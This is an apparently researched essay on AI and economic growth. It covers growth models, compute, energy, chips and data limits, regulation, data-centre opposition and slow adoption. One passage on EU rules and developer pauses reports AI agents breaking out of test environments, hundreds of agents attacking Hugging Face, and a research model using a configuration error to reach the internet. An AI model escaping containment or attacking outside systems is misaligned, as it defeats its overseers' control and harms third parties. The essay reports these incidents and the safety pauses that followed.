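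*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models machines that improve by learning from data. When tasks are essential to one another in this model, automation keeps spreading quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, so capital's share of income rises. This does not by itself imply explosive growth, but it contradicts the version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation in which capital's share falls to zero. We can't yet tell from American data which is right, because capital's share has risen only recently. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, it was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023.

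### Estimates for the next ten years

Some economists add up the savings from tasks that AI can already do instead of simulating the distant future. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would raise American TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. He started with the roughly 20% of work that AI could affect and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of it within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at about 14%. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6% share gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

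Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year, questioning some of Acemoglu's choices of evidence. They calculated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Over ten years, that would add about 7% to TFP. This is well short of explosive growth, but it would be a big change for an economy whose TFP has grown 1.2% a year.

Acemoglu's method multiplies three uncertain numbers, so doubling each raises the result eightfold. His estimates of cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots and similar tools, and AI has improved a great deal since. He also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery. His figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the value of 2023's AI if firms adopted it gradually. It could still be roughly right for the decade, because AI's measured effect on productivity has so far been small.

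### Why harm could come before the benefits

In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. An economy gets the large gains only after machines have taken over nearly every task, while an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link. His example is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

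In the formula for output, with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by only 0.9%, but an attack that destroyed 90% of the software the economy uses would cut output by about half. The model exaggerates the loss because it allows no emergency workarounds, such as going back to paper and cash. Still, most firms could not run for long without their computers.

In his May talk, Jones estimated how much would be worth spending to prevent an AI catastrophe. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, removing it would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. The 1% is an assumption, and Jones acknowledges that the calculation ignores how effective the spending would be. Removing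 only a tenth of the risk would still be worth 0.5% of GDP a year, more than the third of 1%, or about $100 billion, that Jones considers easy to justify for the United States.

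## Energy, chips, data and money as limits on AI progress

Peter McCluskey thinks energy will be one of the bottlenecks once machines can do nearly all human tasks. AI developers already compete for electricity, chips, training text and money, because much of their progress has come from using more compute every year.

To train a language model, developers show it text and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. With more compute, they can train a larger model on more text, and its errors fall at a fairly predictable rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth of the past decade into three factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these give almost fourfold yearly growth, which matches the growth in compute for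 the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, has also improved about threefold a year. Multiplying the three factors gives about elevenfold yearly growth, which the paper rounds down to ten.

### Electricity, chips and memory

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. That is growth of about 15% a year, but the leading AI companies' own demand is rising much faster. A forum discussion of *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the power capacity of Anthropic's computers is growing about threefold a year and had passed 1 gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, by the end of 2025. Tripling every year for five more years would take Anthropic to 243 gigawatts.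 That is more than twice the average power the agency expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2030, so growth has to slow well before then, even if Anthropic's capacity in 2025 was only half the estimate.

A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line takes four to eight years in rich countries, and makers of large gas turbines have orders until around the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip research firm, considers American construction for 2027 largely settled and sees a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk to construction for 2028.

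Developers get around the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site or by splitting a training run between several places. They could also use less power when the grid is busiest. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at peak times.

The supply of chips depends on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Even so, the research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A new chip factory takes roughly three years to build and equip, so manufacturers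 have to decide in 2026 how much to produce in 2029, and if they expect the boom to end, they will build too few factories to sustain it.

Google and Amazon design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, the leading seller, but adds little to total supply because they mostly rely on the same factories as Nvidia. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind within months, but this makes phones and laptops more expensive, and each line can be switched only once.

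### How long spending can keep multiplying

Companies can raise money faster than they can build a power line, but investment cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Suppose the world spends $700 billion on AI data centres in the first year, roughly the right figure for 2026, and world output stays at $120 trillion. Spending would start at about 0.6% of output. The table shows how many years of 2.5-fold growth it would take to reach larger shares.

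| Yearly growth in spending | 2% of world output | 5% | 10% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 years | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
| 1.2-fold | 6.8 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 28.2 |

Forecasters call the financial limit on AI growth "running out of GDP". In practice, AI spending would hit a limit long before it reached all of world output, because the world puts only about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including homes, roads and factories. British railway building reached about 7% of national income in 1847, at the height of a mania, and then fell sharply.

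If AI raised world economic growth to 10% a year, AI spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would reach a tenth of world output only about four months later than it otherwise would. Revenue matters more in the near term, because investors can stop lending within weeks if it doesn't cover the cost of building AI.

If spending stopped growing, companies would still buy new chips every year, and each dollar would buy more computing than the year before. But based on figures from Genewein and colleagues, the compute they buy would grow about 1.5-fold a year, down from nearly fourfold.

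### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, extra compute helps in two ways. It pays for larger training runs, and it pays for experiments that lead to better algorithms. For the second effect they use Jones's idea production function, with experimental compute in place of researchers. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

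$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of compute and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. As before, λ allows for duplicated research and β for ideas getting harder to find. If everything else on the right stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold, doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019–2025. If spending levelled off and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would take nearly two years to double.

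Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in their horizons. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line, as the theory predicts, but the line flattened a little at the top. Some of the flattening disappeared after they corrected for large Llama models being trained on too little text for their size.

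The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. It projects that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the models have further to go when the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

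The relationship between compute growth and horizon growth is more useful than the dates, because horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period and a company's spending plan can change in months. The estimate that halving compute growth halves horizon growth assumes that researchers' time doesn't limit the search for better algorithms. This assumption matters little, since when Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. They also assume that AI systems won't take over research and speed it up without more compute.

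METR's own researchers expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they wrote that limits on compute would somewhat slow growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. Such investment can help only if developers can find better algorithms, and benefit from them, without more compute.

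### Why better algorithms may need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the biggest past improvements in algorithms gave their full benefit only at large scale. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together accounted for far less than a 22,000-fold gain.

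Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, can relate every word in a passage directly to the words before it. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gap keeps growing with scale, and extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

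A growing budget can make algorithms appear to improve steadily even when nobody invents anything new. Suppose a new algorithm is 10 times as efficient as an old one on a small budget and 100 times as efficient on a large one. A developer who moves from the small budget to the large one will measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If the budget stops growing, the measured improvement stops too.

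The second large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this correction at a factor of 3.7 for 2023 budgets. All the improvements they count multiply to a factor of about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of that, measured logarithmically.

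This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements. It would also make a slowdown in compute more damaging, since developers would get less from the algorithms they already have. But progress would not have to stop, because someone could still invent a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues conclude only that limits on compute "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. They add that researchers could overlook a promising design because it might look unremarkable in small tests.

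The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The factor of 350 therefore depends on a trend continuing at compute budgets many thousands of times larger than any the team tested. The data also stop in 2023, before developers began training models to reason step by step. The paper cites an estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

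### When the text runs out

The DeepMind result also shows how quickly larger models use up text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split the growth equally between parameters and text, both double every year.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that year that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. If training data doubled every year, it would reach that total in about 2028, near the middle of their forecast range of 2026 to 2032. They gave a range because nobody knows exactly how much good text exists or how much future models will use.

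Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as new text. Four passes would stretch the supply by two doublings, or two years. After that, developers need a source of data that grows with compute.

One such source is tasks that a computer can check. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program tests each answer, and developers reinforce whatever led to the correct ones. More compute then produces more training material without people writing each example. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of learning, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a data shortage relatively smoothly.

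Training data for coding models can be checked quite loosely. Dettmers (2026) describes how a small team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a coding model without running any tests on its training examples. They took working software, picked a function at random and told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere beyond it, which was usually untrue. The model made some improvement anyway. The team turned that improvement into a bug report, asked the model to solve the report from scratch and compared the two solutions. If enough lines matched, they kept the attempt as training data. With 32 chips at first and 96 later, they produced a model that, after further training on a particular company's code, could match or beat the model that had taught it on that code.

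The existing model had already learned to program from human code and much more compute, so this experiment shows how little compute it can take to pass a skill on to a smaller model. It is weaker evidence that the best models can keep improving by training on their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the output of the one before, though in later experiments, keeping the human text in the training data largely prevented this.

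Some kinds of work are also much easier to turn into checkable tasks than others. A program can verify a proof, but there is no reliable automatic test of whether a history book is wise or a manager handled a dispute well. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics and programming, but more likely to slow it in work where people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

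### Dettmers and Fu on how far hardware can go

Tim Dettmers, who led the coding project, is best known for methods that let AI models run on cheaper hardware. In December 2025 he published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Dettmers argued that computing is a physical process that consumes resources, and that few ways remain to improve chips. He expected AI systems to keep growing for one or perhaps two more years before further gains became impractical.

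His central argument concerns memory. A processor can work only on data that has reached it, and moving data takes time and energy. Making a processor faster helps little if it spends most of its time waiting for data. Engineers can put a small memory close to the processor, but a very large one has to be further away. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides by the computer architect Hennessy (2026), reports that on older chips, fetching data from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a multiplication took about 4.

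The history of chip performance partly supports Dettmers. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the amount of computing a dollar buys on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use, doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. That is about 1.3-fold growth a year, somewhat slower than the 1.5-fold figure from Genewein and colleagues. Some of the improvement in data-centre GPUs also came from higher power use and higher prices, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

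Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs and predicted that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. The model put the ceiling at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 67 trillion of these, but nearly 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI training. Designers thus got around the expected ceiling by using less precise arithmetic. They have since moved to 8 bits and then 4, roughly doubling the speed with each halving. Little room remains below 4 bits, so Dettmers regards such gains as one-off. He left this area of research in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing.

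Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. *Research POV* (2025), a summary by Together AI, where he is also a vice president, reports his estimate that leading training runs use only about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, and that the figure is often below 10% when models answer users. Fu also argued that existing models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show what the newest and largest clusters can do.

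Fu is right that chips could be used more efficiently, but that would also be a one-off gain. Raising utilization from 20% to a perfect 100% would multiply useful compute by five, equal to about fourteen months of growth at fourfold a year. Reaching a more realistic 50% would equal about eight months. His second point makes Dettmers's forecast harder to test, because improvements in 2026 models partly reflect chips delivered before Dettmers wrote.

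Dettmers's case is stronger for individual chips than for AI as a whole. If chips stopped improving, companies could still increase total compute by buying more of them, until they ran short of money or electricity. The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate on The MAD Podcast, both said that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, were already useful enough to change how people work.

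### Physical limits and Smil's S-curves

The ultimate limits are much further away than the ones developers face now. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 chip uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, over 200 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller but still very large.

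Present technology will stop becoming more energy-efficient long before it reaches Landauer's limit. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that processors built from today's type of transistor could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, that would take about nineteen years. Unlike these physical limits, shortages of power lines, chip factories and memory can be fixed with money and a few years' work, but they can still hold AI back for much of a decade if demand keeps growing faster than companies can build.

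Energy use on Earth cannot grow forever. *To Infinity and Beyond!* (Naudé, 2026) repeats a calculation that if energy use kept growing 2.3% a year, the waste heat would boil the Earth's surface in about 400 years, even if all the energy were clean. Energy use would by then be almost 9,000 times higher than today, roughly equal to all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The calculation doesn't show whether AI will slow down in 2030.

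In *Growth* (2019), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil surveyed how bacteria, trees, engines, cities and economies grow, and concluded that all growth on Earth must eventually end. He warned readers against being dazzled by Moore's law or assuming that any rapid early growth will continue. British coal output and the Japanese economy both grew fast for decades before their growth stopped.

Desrochers (2020) objects in *The Paradoxical Malthusian* that the growth of simple organisms is a poor guide to people, who can trade and combine old things in new ways. He admits that his reply is one-sided. One of his best examples comes from Smil's own book. American oil output peaked in 1970 and declined for almost four decades, much like the second half of a bell curve. Then drillers learned to release oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and output more than doubled.

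Smil is right that each technology has a ceiling, including shale oil. But one could not tell from the oil curve in 2005 that output was about to recover. For AI compute over the next few years, the number of factories, power lines and data centres that companies are building is better evidence than a curve of past growth.

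## How regulation, public opposition and slow adoption hold technology back

Three things delay the benefits of an invention. Companies can build data centres and power lines only where governments and neighbours let them. Many firms, such as drug companies, also need permission to sell what they have made. Even when a technology is legal and on sale, its buyers have to reorganise their work around it, which can take longer than getting any permit.

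A ban on new data centres slows the growth of AI capabilities because it reduces the compute available for training, whereas a hospital that takes ten years to change its routines slows only the use of capabilities that already exist.

### Nuclear power and new drugs

In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", yet nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out. American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactors finished before and after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The later reactors took more than twice as long to build and, adjusted for inflation, cost nearly three times as much per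 unit of capacity. Regulators had demanded new safety systems, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to install them.

Tighter rules don't fully explain the decline in US reactor construction. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues concluded in 2020 that over half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so the finding doesn't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management. Reported costs fell in South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly.

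Nuclear safety rules protect people from accidents like the one at Chernobyl in 1986, which drove more than 300,000 from their homes. But a nuclear regulator doesn't have to weigh the smoke that people breathe when a utility builds a coal plant instead. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even counting nuclear accidents.

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe. After the sedative thalidomide injured some 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, Congress in 1962 also required companies to prove that a drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell from about 42 to 16. But Henry Grabowski and colleagues found a decline in Britain too, although it had no such law at the time. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United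 States and threefold in Britain. By that comparison, something common to both countries cut American research productivity to about a third of its earlier level, and the law halved what remained.

Some of the drugs that regulation kept off the market were no loss. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,443 products that it had approved before 1962 on safety alone, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Delay also depends on how many reviewers an agency employs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. The median approval time for standard new drugs then fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, while the standard of proof stayed much the same.

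### Dourado's argument about the regulated third of the economy

The economist Eli Dourado is sceptical that AI will transform growth because regulation and complex physical processes hold back housing, energy, transport and health. These sectors make up more than a third of American GDP, according to The Gradient. Better AI doesn't remove the rules, so software that designs a cheaper block of flats is no help in a suburb that permits only detached houses. If a drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and review, AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total only from 10 years to 7.3.

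Stagnation in regulated industries could greatly limit growth in the whole economy. If productivity in the regulated third of the economy didn't improve, making the other two-thirds infinitely productive would raise output by only about 60%, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula with their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

The most common reply to this argument is that AI will soon automate AI research and that the resulting intelligence will overcome the remaining hurdles. The Gradient answers that many of the same hurdles stand in the way of automating that research. Greater intelligence also won't necessarily remove rules that reflect people's preferences. Neighbours who vote against a block of flats may understand the case for it and still prefer to keep the view from their homes.

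A more persuasive argument is that AI could achieve more under the existing rules. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that picked better candidates could double the number of approvals without shortening any trials. AI can also draft permit applications, but it helps opponents just as much. The journalist Callum Williams, quoted in The Gradient, imagines a resident using GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection to a planning application in five minutes, and someone then having to answer it.

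Governments also change rules when enough people want what the rules forbid. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the American ban on supersonic passenger flights over land, which was one of The Gradient's examples. Other rules have made technology work better, such as the exhaust limits that forced carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Dourado's argument is therefore a good reason to expect housing and medicine to change slowly over the next decade or two, but it applies less to AI itself. When he made it in 2023, American companies needed no licence to train or sell a language model, and few people objected to data centres.

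### Opposition to data centres

Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition ended six American data-centre projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. A broader count by Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, includes delays. The table's 2025 figure comes from Fortune, the next from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the one after that from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row is a separate count by Relae of projects that communities stopped outright, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

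| Period | What the count includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae had counted only seven stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 16 projects stopped in 2026, local governments refused permission for seven and blocked four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Residents worry about noise, water and, above all, who pays for new power lines. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year.

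Local moratoriums have hardly slowed data center construction so far. SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of them against the records of individual projects and found that they had delayed only three US projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). A moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications, so it doesn't affect projects that already have approval. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums, including a statewide one in New York, to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Because yearly additions are more than doubling, a loss of that size would set the build-out back by about a month at most.

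Satellite images show a similar pattern. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from a record spring, but October was the second-busiest month ever, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). About 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as was already operating.

The bigger risk is to projects that nobody has started. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly restrict data centres before a developer has proposed one. Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and those states have 41% of planned American capacity. Since a data centre takes two or three years to build, the pauses would mostly reduce the compute available from about 2028. Developers may also move to other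 states, and opposition would then affect where AI companies build more than how much they build.

Texas imposed two pauses on data centre projects in 2026. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped letting new ones of 75 megawatts or more switch on. In September Abbott halted their environmental permits. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that he first wanted to know how the projects would affect the grid, household electricity bills and water. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, officials were issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

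The queue that ERCOT is auditing held more than 474 gigawatts of requests in August, about five times Texas's record demand. Much of it is speculative. ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study and put only 66 gigawatts in the top tier, so a count of stalled requests would greatly exaggerate the lost compute. But Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in November and has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January.

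Of the measures governments have tried, limiting the growth of compute could slow AI capabilities the most. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. The pauses of 2026 have reduced compute growth by far less than half.

### Rules for AI models and pauses by their developers

The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers soon faced their first test, because AI agents at several companies had broken out of their developers' closed test environments. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

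On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about such incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners want her to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. It is unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October.

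Removing a model from the European market would slow its use there. The developer could go on training it elsewhere, so progress in capabilities would slow only indirectly, through lost revenue. Some of the EU's rules are narrower still. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban protects victims, most of them women and girls, and hardly slows technological progress.

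AI developers have interrupted their own training more directly than any government has. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had set teams of agents to look for ways out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found.

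On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is about six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and gives Anthropic time to move staff to safety work and protect its models from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would continue it (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

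A pause in training slows capabilities, but these pauses were short. If time horizons double every seven months, a six-week pause delays progress by about a fifth of a doubling, and progress can then continue at its old rate. A rival that keeps training can also take the lead during the pause. A pause in releases mainly slows use, because the developer can still work with a model it doesn't sell.

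Anthropic's other new rule could matter more in the long run. The company will wait 14 days before using each newly trained model for AI research. If it trained a new model every ten weeks, its researchers would spend a fifth of their time using the previous one.

### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and looked for an answer in the history of electric power. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. By 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half.

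In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place, which saved some fuel but little else.

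The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then spread the factory over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to scrap it. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn the new layouts. In the 1920s, annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

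His account explains how an invention can be useful for decades before it appears in the productivity figures. It doesn't show that AI will take forty years. Software runs on computers that firms already own, so they don't have to wait for a building to wear out before adopting it. An AI system might also advise a firm on how to reorganize its work, which an electric motor couldn't do.

### AI as Normal Technology and its critics

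Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the first use of those products and the reorganisation that follows. Benchmarks measure the methods, which improve quickly, but people and institutions set the pace of the later stages.

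Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They also question how quickly AI has spread. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

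The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied later that year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people adopt chatbots on their own initiative, including in professions such as medicine and law that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be slow. This shows that individuals can adopt AI faster than their employers, although a doctor can consult a chatbot without changing how the hospital is organised.

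A more serious objection is that AI could speed up AI research without spreading through the economy. That research takes place in a few companies whose staff are keen to use new models and need no outside approval. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Their forecast would also be less convincing if AI systems became good enough to take over a whole job, because employers could then use them without redesigning the work around them.

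### What firms and users report

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is quick for a business technology, but "use" can mean anything from one employee using a chatbot to an automated warehouse.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in a 2026 study summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, implying about 0.6% fewer staff. Executives may not notice that an employee now finishes a report in half the time, especially if the employee doesn't tell them. The past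 three years they were asked about also began well before AI agents could do much work on their own.

Programming should be the easiest case, since developers took up AI early and need no permit to publish most software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan in September 2026. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and make the parts work together. Downloads did not rise in step with releases, so some of the extra software may have found few users.

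Consumers have moved much faster. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch. AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 and, according to press reports, over $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

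These figures are compatible with the executives' answers. The two companies' combined revenue of about $105 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so it could triple twice more and still be under 1%. Revenue also understates the benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would want for giving up chatbots, and the total far exceeded what the companies earn.

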